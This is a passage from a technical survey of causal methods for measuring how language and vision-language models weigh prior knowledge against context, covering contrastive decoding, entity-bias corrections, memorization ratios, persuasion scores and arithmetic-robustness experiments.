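Better answers after subtracting an estimate of the prior don't prove that the estimate was about right, although people usually defend these methods by assuming they do. Two studies of vision-language models show why.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture and for which the right answer is "yes" half the time. Given a noisy image, the model LLaVA-v1.5 mostly answered "no". Visual contrastive decoding subtracts that prediction, so it pushed the model's answers toward "yes" whatever the picture contained. Accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent on one part of the benchmark, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent on another, where it had said "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible"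 to the prompt produced similar gains.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined individual corrections on questions that LLaVA-v1.5 answered with "yes". The correction should have lowered the score of "yes" when the object was absent, but it raised it by an average of 3.32, compared with 3.60 when the object was present. The correction's AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.523, close to chance. Applying the same well-chosen constant correction to every question gave higher accuracy than visual contrastive decoding or either of two related methods.

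In a captioning test, 57.4 percent of captions produced by ordinary sampling mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 57.2 percent under visual contrastive decoding. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the method's correction with random noise of the same average size and spread, the rate was 51.4 percent. Always choosing the most likely token gave 50.0 percent. Sampling with only the plausibility constraint gave 53.4 percent, because the constraint removes unlikely tokens and so brings sampling closer to always choosing the most likely one.

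Even with these results, the difference between the two runs is exactly the effect of replacing this image with that noisy copy, on this model's logits, with the earlier words fixed. The mistake is to treat the noisy run as prior knowledge alone. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activations during that run, and it still predicted whether the object was in the picture, with an AUC of 0.777. Some of the image's contribution is therefore in both runs and cancels out. The difference also includes the model's tendency to answer "no" to a noisy picture, which is neither knowledge about the world nor information from the image.

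Gains on text are ambiguous for a similar reason. On NQ-Swap, the correct answer is always the one in the passage, so anything that pushes the model toward the passage improves the score. Lee and colleagues tested a method that keeps the passage in both runs and changes only the instruction. It scored 64.3 on NQ-Swap, compared with 62.4 for context-aware decoding and 56.9 for ordinary sampling, even though it never computes the model's prediction without the passage.

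## Changing the named entity or the added passage in question answering

When a researcher removes a passage or an image, the model's output reflects both its prior knowledge and its response to an incomplete input. Replacing text instead of deleting it partly avoids this problem. Two studies of question answering do this, one by changing the names in a text and the other by changing the statement before a question.

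### Two kinds of information in a name

In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates's relation to Microsoft in that sentence was "founder" or "visitor". The model answered "founder", which the sentence doesn't say. They call this reliance on facts learned about the names in training "entity bias".

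Their causal graph has three variables. $X$ is the input text, $E$ is the names in it, and $Y$ is the answer. Arrows lead from $X$ and from $E$ to $Y$. A third arrow leads from $E$ to $X$ if the writer started with the names, or from $X$ to $E$ if the writer started with the situation. Observational data cannot distinguish these two versions. To remove the influence of the particular names, Wang and colleagues use the same adjustment formula as in the drug example:

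$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_E P(Y \mid X, E)\,P(E)$$

For this to make sense, $X$ must be the text with the names left blank, because the names can't change while the full text stays fixed. Suppose three pairs of names are equally common, and the model gives "visitor" a probability of 0.3 for Gates and Microsoft, 0.8 for the second pair and 0.9 for the third. The formula averages these to give 0.67 for the sentence with blanks.

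The direction of the third arrow affects how we interpret the formula, but we can't infer it from the data. If the names influence the text, they are a confounder, and the formula gives the effect of the text. If the text determines the names, they are a mediator, and setting the text would change them too. Comparing two texts with the formula then gives an average of controlled direct effects, which leaves out the indirect effect through the names. An experimenter can put any name in any sentence, so this average is well defined in both cases.

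A name also carries information that the model needs. "Bill Gates" indicates a person, and a model can't distinguish "born in city" from "born in country" without information about whether a name refers to a city or a country. Masking the name removes this information along with the stored associations. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the name with similar ones, which should preserve what the names have in common and weaken what is specific to one of them.

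### Replacing a name with its neighbors

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. For every token in a name, the training method finds the three tokens with the closest embeddings and replaces the original embedding with a random weighted average of all four. At test time it uses the center of the region that these averages cover. In the illustration by Wang and colleagues, the center of a region around Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos still represents a person but is less closely tied to founding Microsoft. In the experiments the neighbors were single tokens, not whole names, so some may have been spelling variants rather than other executives.

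They tested the method on relation extraction, which identifies how two names in a sentence are related, and on reading comprehension. Each task had one test set like the training data and another with changed names. The relation extraction scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the reading comprehension scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Training method | Relations, similar data | Relations, changed names | Reading, similar data | Reading, changed names |
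|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Names masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Neighboring embeddings | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

On changed names, the method scored 5.7 points higher than ordinary training for relations and 9.1 points higher for reading, but only 2.2 and 1.4 points higher than random replacement. For reading, Wang and colleagues also applied it to training passages whose answers had already been replaced with other names, so most of the 9.1 points probably came from ordinary substitution. For relations, telling the model the type of each name raised the score on changed names from 62.3 to 68.9, a slightly larger gain than the neighbors gave. Using both raised it to 71.8, so the neighbors help even when the model is given the type.

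The second version changes only the prompt, so it works for models whose weights researchers can't access. It replaces a name with a placeholder such as "subject_entity", asks the model for two similar names, and adds a sentence saying that the placeholder can be the original name or either of the similar ones. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "visitor". On reading questions with replaced answers, exact matches were up to 20.5 points higher than with the best competing prompt. For relations, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model still gives its old answer, was up to 17.6 points lower.

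Without the sentence that defines the placeholders, F1 on relations fell from 71.8 to 37.9. The memorization ratio rose considerably when Gates and Microsoft held the same position in the two lists in that sentence, apparently because GPT-3.5 could pair them up again. The new prompt therefore weakens the influence of prior knowledge but doesn't remove it. The difference between answers to the old and new prompts also doesn't isolate that influence, because the new prompt contains an unusual placeholder and an extra sentence.

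### The memorization ratio

The memorization ratio comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They start with questions that a model answers correctly from a passage, swap the answer for another name, as in NQ-Swap, and ask again. In their example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany". If $p_o$ is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute, the ratio is

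$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The formula excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 10 percent of the time, the substitute 10 percent and something else 80 percent has a ratio of 0.5, the same as a model that splits evenly between the original and the substitute. When Wang and colleagues left the placeholders undefined, GPT-3.5's ratio fell to zero, but its F1 also nearly halved. The ratio is therefore informative only alongside the share of other answers.

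A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it. Some smaller models almost never named a book's correct author, but they also couldn't name the author when the prompt had no false statement. Selecting questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage doesn't rule this out, because the model may have taken the answer from the passage.

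The training procedure also affects the ratio. Longpre and colleagues trained question-answering models with one retrieved passage per question, and larger models had higher ratios. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6 percent on one dataset and 8.5 percent on another for a model trained with several passages per question.

Even for one model and one false statement, the wording of the question can change the result almost completely. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a plain question about a country's capital with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of {country} is". For Qwen3-14B, the share of memorized answers differed by 95 percentage points between the two. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29 to 93 percent when about 128 tokens of unrelated prose separated the statement from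 the question. In other model families, such prose often had the opposite effect. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that the stated authority of a claim also matters. A percentage for "reliance on memory" is therefore specific to the prompt used to measure it.

### What a replacement must preserve

A replacement should change one fact and leave the rest of the task intact. At a minimum, it should be the same type of entity as the original, such as a person for a person or a date for a date. Longpre and colleagues asked people to check their automatic substitutions. The substitute fitted the passage grammatically in 84 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for the original answers, and people found the intended answer in 82 percent of the altered passages, compared with 91 percent of the originals. Some of a model's "other" answers may therefore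 come from damaged passages rather than from a conflict with prior knowledge.

Longpre and colleagues also replaced names with aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This is a useful control because it changes the wording but not the fact, so if a model's answer becomes wrong, the unfamiliar wording is the cause.

Replacing one name can also make a text contradict itself, for example when a person's new birth date is later than their date of death. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to prevent this in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles. The rules preserve the order of dates, make parts add up to totals, match each country with the adjective for its people, and keep numbers within a plausible range. A program then replaced every name, number and date with a fictitious one. An AI agent did the drafting and 15 people did the checking. The work,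 which included 12 questions per article, took about 200 hours.

All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, with average drops of 6.5 to 8.1 points. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models showed a statistically significant drop. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67 to 92.30 percent.

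This experiment comes close to a condition that CoCo could not produce, a model with the document but without the relevant prior knowledge. A model processing an article about an invented space program still has its prior knowledge of English, but no stored facts about the program. The drop in accuracy is an estimate of what the prior contributes when the document is present, but it may also include unwanted effects, for instance if invented names split into more tokens or are harder to track.

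When a model failed on a fictitious reasoning question, its answer matched the original fact in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that copying memorized answers isn't the main reason for the errors. This holds for the errors but doesn't show how the models answered the original questions. The name "Apollo" in a prompt may lead a model to recall a memorized date, which an invented name can't do. Longpre and colleagues leave the names in the question unchanged, so the model can still answer from memory instead of from the passage.

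When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers with fictitious ones, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious and then partly recovered. A text with half its names changed still leads the model to recall stored facts and contradicts some of them, while a completely fictitious text mostly does neither.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Longpre and colleagues' ratio counts whole answers, so it misses a context that raises an answer's probability from 1 to 40 percent without making it the most likely one. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead compare the full distribution of answers under different contexts. Let $q(e)$ be a question about an entity $e$, such as a country, let $c$ be a context placed before it, and let $a$ be an answer. Write $p_c(a)$ for the probability of the answer after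 the context, $p(a \mid c, q(e))$, and $\bar{p}(a)$ for the baseline, $p(a \mid q(e))$. The persuasion score of the context is

$$\psi(c, q(e)) = \sum_a p_c(a) \log \frac{p_c(a)}{\bar{p}(a)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The susceptibility score of the entity is the average persuasion score over contexts:

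$$\chi(q(e)) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q(e)) = H(A \mid q(e)) - H(A \mid C, q(e))$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The susceptibility score is therefore the mutual information between the context and the answer, which is how much learning which context the model received reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average.

Du and colleagues define the baseline $p(a \mid q(e))$ as the average over contexts, $\sum_c p(c)\,p(a \mid c, q(e))$, and the equality with mutual information depends on this averaging. The baseline can be mistaken for the model's answer without any context, and *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a comparison of the answers before and after adding the context.

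The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose that, without context, a model gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Slovenia and "Oz" the remaining 0.1. Two statements are equally likely to precede the question. The scores below use natural logarithms and are in nats.

| Statement before the question | Probability of "Ljubljana" | Score against the average | Score against no context |
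|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| The capital of Slovenia is Oz | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The true statement leaves the model's original answer unchanged, but it has the higher persuasion score because 0.9 is further from the average than 0.5 is when distance is measured by the divergence. The susceptibility score is 0.10. If both statements named Oz and had the same effect, every score measured against the average would be zero, even though each statement lowered the probability of "Ljubljana" by 0.4. Susceptibility measures how much the answer varies between contexts, so it misses any effect that all the contexts share.

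For an unfamiliar country, the probability of the first answer might be 0.9 after one statement and 0.1 after the other. The average would be 0.5 and the susceptibility 0.37 nats, more than three times the value for Slovenia.

### Familiar and unfamiliar entities

Du and colleagues tested this difference on 122 kinds of question, such as those about capitals or official languages. For each kind, they used 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4. They built 600 contexts from plain, emphatic and negated statements, weighted them equally, and tested six Pythia models. They used next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole answers.

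With Pythia-6.9B, familiar entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question and 61 of 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. The smallest model showed no significant difference. Scores were also lower for entities that occurred more often near their answers in the training text, but the rank correlation was weak, at −0.23. This supports the idea that a model's answers about familiar entities are harder to influence, though the effect is far from uniform.

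Each entity appears in only six of the 600 contexts, so 99 percent of the contexts used to compute its susceptibility score are about something else. An invented entity may therefore have a high score mainly because irrelevant statements distract the model, rather than because the model accepts new facts about the entity. Contexts that mentioned the entity had higher persuasion scores for 95 to 100 percent of the kinds of open question, depending on the model, but they contribute too little to the average to show which explanation is right.

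A high persuasion score also does not necessarily mean that the model follows the context, because a context can change the model's answer distribution a lot without moving it toward the answer the context states. For Pythia-6.9B, contexts whose answer the model gave had significantly higher scores than other contexts for 59 percent of the types of open question, but for only 34 percent of the types of yes-or-no question.

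Later results show that familiarity doesn't affect all models in this way. Fouilhé and colleagues found that only 17 of 31 models, by their criterion, kept the memorized capital more often for countries with more frequent names. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such relation. It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the Pythia models, so it may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, the word frequencies used in the study may not match those in Qwen's training text.

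### When mutual information measures an effect

Mutual information alone doesn't establish a causal effect, as the game with two dice shows. But susceptibility has a causal interpretation in the experiment by Du and colleagues because they choose the contexts and keep the question and weights fixed. Then $p(a \mid c, q(e))$ equals $p(a \mid do(c), q(e))$, so the contexts cause any differences in the answers.

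This could fail with records of ordinary use, because people who paste in a passage may also phrase their questions differently, which would make phrasing a confounder. Analysts would have to hold the rest of the prompt fixed, not just the entity. Even when an experimenter assigns the contexts, the score depends on how often each one is used, so it describes the model and that set of contexts together.

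*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a related quantity, causal information gain, directly in terms of interventions. The experimenter sets $X$ to values drawn from a chosen distribution $X'$, which must be independent of the other variables in the model, as *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) specifies. The gain is the uncertainty about $Y$ before the intervention minus the average uncertainty after it:

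$$I_c(Y \mid do(X \sim X')) = H(Y) - H_c(Y \mid do(X \sim X'))$$

Unlike mutual information, this difference can be negative, as *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) notes. In the Slovenian example, if we treat the question without a statement as the state before the intervention, the entropy is 0.33 nats before and 0.51 on average after a statement, so the gain is −0.18. The statements make the model less certain on average, but its susceptibility is still positive because susceptibility is calculated by subtracting the same 0.51 from the entropy of the average answer, 0.61. Both calculations use assigned contexts but have different baselines.

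### Movement toward a particular answer

Persuasion scores show how much a distribution changes but not in which direction. The targeted persuasion score of Nguyen and colleagues measures whether the context moves the model toward an answer that the researcher has chosen:

$$\rho = W(p(\cdot \mid q), \sigma) - W(p(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the target distribution, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between answers. The baseline is the model's answer without the context. If the target is a single answer $a^*$ and moving all the probability there costs 1, the distance is $1 - p(a^*)$, and the score becomes

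$$\rho = p(a^* \mid c, q) - p(a^* \mid q)$$

This is the effect that adding the context has on the probability of the chosen answer when the question is fixed. With "Oz" as the target, the false statement about Slovenia scores $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, and the true statement scores zero. CoCo uses the same scale.

A second version of the score accounts for some answers being closer to the target than others. For movie ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues weight probability moved between two ratings by the difference between the ratings, divided by 9. If the target is 9, the score is the increase in the average rating, divided by 9. A review that raises the average from 5 to 6.8 scores 0.2, even if the most likely rating stays the same.

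They used this version to test where a negative review has the most influence among nine positive ones. In Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, it had more influence in the first or last position than in the middle. The ratings the models gave didn't show this pattern. In another test, a model placed sentences from British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale. Adding detailed definitions moved its ratings toward those of experts by an average score of only 0.016 for economic sentences and 0.011 for social ones.

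The score requires a finite list of answers, and in practice Nguyen and colleagues also used only next-token probabilities. Running the model without the context also brings back the problem of an incomplete input, though a question about a country or a well-known movie makes sense without a passage.

### When the passage and prior knowledge agree

If a passage contains a fact that the model already knows, a correct answer doesn't show which source the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared nine models' internal activations with and without a passage. A classifier could use the differences to tell whether the passage was likely to have been in the training data, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95. Measures based on the probability of the text had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.60. But a model can take an answer from a passage that was in its training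 data, so Yu and colleagues don't claim to identify the source of any single answer.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, try to identify whether an answer comes from prior knowledge or from the input. They use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To get examples with a known source, they first test whether a model can recall a name without a Wikipedia passage. If it can, they remove the name from the passage, so that a correct completion has to come from prior knowledge. If it can't, they leave the name in, so that the answer has to come from the passage. This avoids the contradictions that earlier probes needed for training.

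A linear probe at the first token of the answer reached an F1 between 0.91 and 0.92 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that used only the text of the prompt reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains only part of the result. On two other question-answering datasets, the probe's accuracy ranged from 92 to more than 99 percent.

A probe trained on these labels might only detect whether the answer appears in the passage, because in the training examples the source is the passage exactly when it does. Brink and colleagues tested this with unrelated paragraphs that contained the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex probe's to 0.541. When known facts came with irrelevant paragraphs, the linear probe attributed 92 percent of answers to prior knowledge, so it wasn't merely detecting the presence of a paragraph.

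When either source was enough, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of the answers to the passage, but these cases have no correct label. By construction, the model had already answered the questions without the passage, so removing the passage would often leave the answer the same. The passage could then have almost no total effect on the answer, even if the model's activations resemble those of a model that takes the answer from its input.

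## Arithmetic word problems with the correct answer held fixed

The correct answer to an arithmetic problem can be calculated from the input, so an experimenter can change the input while keeping the correct answer the same, and check whether the model's answer also stays the same. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) does this with short word problems, such as one in which Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more.

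Their causal graph starts from two inputs, the numbers $N$ and the story $T$. The story determines the operations $O$, here an addition, and the surface wording $S$, which is irrelevant to the calculation. $G$ is the correct result and $R$ is the model's answer. The arrows are

$$T \to O, \quad T \to S, \quad N \to G, \quad O \to G, \quad G \to R, \quad N \to R, \quad O \to R, \quad S \to R$$

A model that solves the problem properly responds to the numbers only through $G$. The direct arrow from $N$ to $R$ represents any other influence of the numbers, such as the model's familiarity with some of them from training. Stolfo and colleagues give the example of a model that might get 100 + 100 right partly because it has often seen the number 100.

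### Four changes to one problem

The experimenter blocks the path through $G$ by calculating the correct answer and picking new numbers that give the same answer. The examples in this table are invented, except the one about Mark's trees.

| Change | New problem | Result | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, same result | Mark has 10 trees and plants 15 more | 25 | Direct effect of the numbers |
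| Numbers, new result | Mark has 12 trees and plants 20 more | 32 | Total effect of the numbers |
| Story, same operation | A shop has 12 hats and orders 13 more | 25 | Direct effect of the wording |
| Story, new operation | A box has 12 rows of 13 chocolates | 156 | Total effect of the story |

Let $P$ be the model's distribution of answers before the change, $P'$ the one after it, and $\delta$ a measure of how much they differ. The effects of the numbers are

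$$TCE(N \text{ on } R) = E_{n' \sim P(N)}\left[\delta(P, P')\right]$$

$$DCE(N \to R) = E_{n' \sim P(N \mid G)}\left[\delta(P, P')\right]$$

The direct and total effects differ only in how the new numbers $n'$ are chosen. For the direct effect, they must give the original result. The formula for the total effect allows any numbers, but in their experiments Stolfo and colleagues chose numbers that change the result.

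They could not change the operation without changing the wording, because a story about multiplying uses different words from a story about adding. They therefore compared the total effect of the story with the direct effect of the wording to roughly estimate how much the operation matters.

### Change of answer and change in confidence

The first outcome measure is whether the model's most likely answer changes. It equals 1 if the answers $r$ and $r'$ differ and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of pairs in which the answer changed.

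The second, relative change in confidence, uses the probabilities of the two correct results, $g$ before the change and $g'$ after it:

$$\delta_{rcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{P(g) - P'(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g') - P(g')}{P(g')} \right)$$

When the correct answer stays the same, the measure simplifies to $(a-b)^2/2ab$, where $a$ is the probability of the correct answer before the change and $b$ is its probability afterward. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 both give 0.25.

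If the correct result changes, the measure can become very large, because it divides by the probability of a number that is wrong for the problem. Suppose each correct result has a probability of 0.05 for its own problem and 0.0001 for the other one. The relative change is then 499. If changing the numbers but not the result halves the probability of the correct result, the direct effect is 0.25. The total effect is then about 2,000 times the direct effect, although the model may get every problem wrong. The measure can also be negative if each correct result is more likely for the other problem, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense.

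### Results for the GPT models

Stolfo and colleagues took 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three from public collections of word problems. They reworded each question as an unfinished statement, so the model's next token would be the answer. They used only whole numbers no larger than 300, so each was a single token. They generated 500 pairs of problems per template for most models, but only 20 for GPT-3, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA.

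The main experiments covered thirteen GPT models: five versions of GPT-2, four open models from the research group EleutherAI, and four versions of GPT-3. The GPT-3 interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens, so the confidence figures for those models are approximate.

The total effect of the numbers, measured by relative change in confidence, was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX. But both models changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed, with a gap of only 5.2 percentage points in GPT-NeoX.

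GPT-3 Davinci-003 did far better. It changed its answer in 17 percent of the pairs with the same correct result. The gap between the total and direct effects of the numbers was 84 points, so it must have changed its answer in nearly all the pairs with different results. For the story and its wording, the gap was 76 points. But on problems with three numbers, it changed its answer 87 percent of the time when the correct result stayed the same.

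In separate tests of LLaMA, the gap for the numbers grew with model size. It was 9.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 9.5 in Alpaca, the same model after instruction tuning. Alpaca's total and direct effects were both smaller than LLaMA's, so it changed its answer less often both when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

As a check, Stolfo and colleagues removed the question from the problems. The total and direct effects became about equal, which suggests that the models weren't simply recognizing patterns in the stories.

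### What the direct effect includes

These models are several generations old, but the experiment still raises the question of why a model's answer changes when the correct result doesn't. The change shows that the numbers influenced the model in some way other than through the correct result. Familiarity could be the reason, but ordinary calculation errors have the same effect.

A model could have direct effects like Davinci-003's without any preference for familiar numbers. If it solves a share $p$ of problems, makes its errors independently, and never gives the same wrong answer twice, it gives the same answer to both problems in a pair only when it solves both. Its direct effect is then $1 - p^2$. With $p = 0.91$, the direct effect is 0.17 and the total effect is 1, much like Davinci-003's on problems with two numbers. With $p = 0.36$, the direct effect is 0.87, as it is for Davinci-003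 on problems with three numbers.

Swapping the numbers can also make a sum harder. Replacing Mark's 12 and 13 with 6 and 19 keeps the total at 25 but adds a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that language models tend to anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. This works fairly well for two numbers but much less well for more, which might partly explain why Davinci-003 became so unstable on problems with three numbers.

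Stolfo and colleagues also required an immediate answer, with no written steps. Cheng, Cao and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models under the same restriction in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025). They found that wrong answers came overwhelmingly from the arithmetic, not from failing to work out which calculation the problem required. Much of the direct effect of the numbers is therefore probably due to poor arithmetic.

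The method also misses one kind of prior knowledge. Distil-GPT-2, the smallest model, gave round results such as 10, 20 and 30 a higher probability than others, whichever two numbers added up to them. If the correct result is 20 before and after the change, this preference favors the same answer both times, so it doesn't appear in the direct effect.

A low direct effect needs to be considered together with the total effect, because it isn't always a good sign. A model that answers "10" to every problem has a direct effect of zero, but its total effect is also zero.

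### Why total minus direct is not an indirect effect

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not give the effect through the correct result here. Pearl's total indirect effect is the total effect minus the natural direct effect, but both must be measured for the same change in the cause. Here, the direct effect comes from changing 12 and 13 to 10 and 15, and the total effect from changing them to 12 and 20.

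To get the natural direct effect of the second change, the experimenter would have to give the model 12 and 20 while keeping the correct sum at 25. No problem can do this, because the numbers and the operation determine $G$. In the aspirin example, someone could impose an unusual combination of treatment and aspirin. The model also receives only the text, not $G$, so an experimenter who wanted to change the sum separately would have to find where the network represents it. For the change to 10 and 15, the direct effect equals the total effect because $G$ stays the same.

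Even for a single change, distances don't add up as Pearl's effects do. Suppose the birth-control pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis by two percentage points and lowers it by two by preventing pregnancies, without any interaction. Pearl's effects are $+2$ and $-2$, and the total is zero. A distance ignores the signs, so both effects have size 2, but the total is still zero. Subtracting the direct effect from the total then gives $-2$, which cannot be a distance. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective*, define total, direct and indirect effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and note that opposing direct and indirect effects can each be large while the total effect is zero.

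On some tasks, though, signed differences can cancel out. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) applies the method of Stolfo and colleagues to a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "I do not have any brown sugar" follows from "I do not have any sugar", but without the "not", the sentence about sugar follows from the one about brown sugar. The paper defines the total effect as the average prediction after a change minus the average before it. If half the changes switch the correct answer from "yes" to "no" and the other half do the reverse, a model that always answers correctly has a total effect of zero.

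Their follow-up, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024), instead defines the effects as the share of predictions that change, which is how they had already calculated them. When the pair of words changed, one version of BART changed its prediction in 76.6 percent of the cases where it should have and 26.8 percent of the cases where it shouldn't have. A smaller BERT model did so in 35.0 and 34.1 percent, so it hardly distinguished the two kinds of case.

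For one model, RoBERTa, the total effect of changing the rest of the sentence was smaller than the direct effect. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, since they drew the two sets of changes independently. That may be right, but the total effect need not be larger even with unlimited data, because the two sets contain different changes.

In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) do subtract one share from the other. They start with questions that a model answers correctly, such as "What is 50 times 20?", and mask either the 50, which makes the question unanswerable, or a less important word. Let $B$ be the event that the answer changes in the first case and $A$ the event that it changes in the second. Their measure is $P(B) - P(A)$, which they call the approximated direct causal effect of a question's meaning. In Stolfo and colleagues' terms, it is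 a total effect minus a direct one.

The difference can be written as

$$P(B) - P(A) = P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ and not } B)$$

If a model never changes its answer after the superficial edit alone, the last term is zero, and the difference is the share of questions for which the model changed its answer only because the meaning changed. The difference also equals that share under a weaker condition, that the model changes its answer after the other edit whenever it does so after the superficial one. Han and colleagues assume something similar in a theorem about their measure. The condition can't hold for Llama-3-8B on a test of whether one sentence implies another, because the measure was negative there.

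The measure was positive for most of the 12 models and five tasks, and zero for a network with random weights. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other closed models depended more on meaning than on surface form. The Llama models were more sensitive to surface form, although less so as they got larger. The comparison shows how models respond to the two kinds of edit, but the edits leave different wording behind, so the difference only approximates the effect of meaning with the wording held fixed, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

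### Newer tests

Recent studies use similar interventions but mostly keep the numbers' values and change how the problem expresses them. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) rewrote quantities as fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or exactly converted units. Five open-weight systems answered 96.9 to 99.6 percent of the original problems correctly. They gave the same answer to every version of 85.1 to 98.1 percent of the problems, and gave the same wrong answer every time on at most 0.3 percent. For systems this accurate, a change of answer nearly always means an error on at least one version.

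Scoring errors can also make performance appear to change when it hasn't. With a stricter scoring program, performance had appeared to collapse, mostly because the program couldn't parse scientific notation written as a multiplication. But some of the errors were real. Mistral Small 4 solved only 69.9 percent of the problems with converted units, and 265 of its answers were off by an exact power of ten.

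*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of grade-school problems that differ only in the characters' names or in number formats, such as "60%" and "60 percent". It counts a pair only if the model solves the original and fails on the variant. This excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but it also excludes pairs where the model fails on the original and solves the variant, so a model with random errors would seem to be harmed by the edits.

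Other tests also change the correct result, as Stolfo and colleagues did to measure the total effect. Replacing a number takes care because it can be part of a phrase. In an example from *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), Natalia sells "half as many" clips in May as in April. To change the divisor from 2 to 5, the program has to write "a fifth as many", because "5 clips" would turn a proportion into a fixed amount.

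The GSM-Symbolic test replaces details in grade-school math problems. Models scored lower on the new versions, and the paper that introduced the test interpreted this as a sign that they lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested 20 models and found a statistically significant difference in scores for only eight. Part of the difference in those eight was due to the new versions tending to contain larger numbers.

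## Treating the training data as the cause

Changing a passage, an image or a word problem doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has the same prior knowledge before and after the change. CoCo's derivation includes a summarizer without prior knowledge, but only as a term that cancels. To change the prior knowledge itself, researchers can change the training text it comes from and train a new model. Because this is expensive, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the result without retraining.

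One of their examples is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in", followed by a blank. A model might answer "Chicago" only because Obama and Chicago often occur together, and ignore the word "born". Elazar and colleagues estimate the effects of three features of the training text:

- whether it contains the exact sentence, such as "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta"
- which object occurs most often with a phrase such as "is the capital of", regardless of the subject
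- which object most often shares a sentence with the subject, regardless of the phrase

### The graph and the back-door criterion

In outline, with shorter names for the variables, their graph has these arrows:

$$F \to C, \quad F \to U, \quad P \to U, \quad C \to U, \quad U \to D \to \Theta \to \hat{Y}, \quad F \to Q, \quad P \to Q, \quad Q \to \hat{Y}$$

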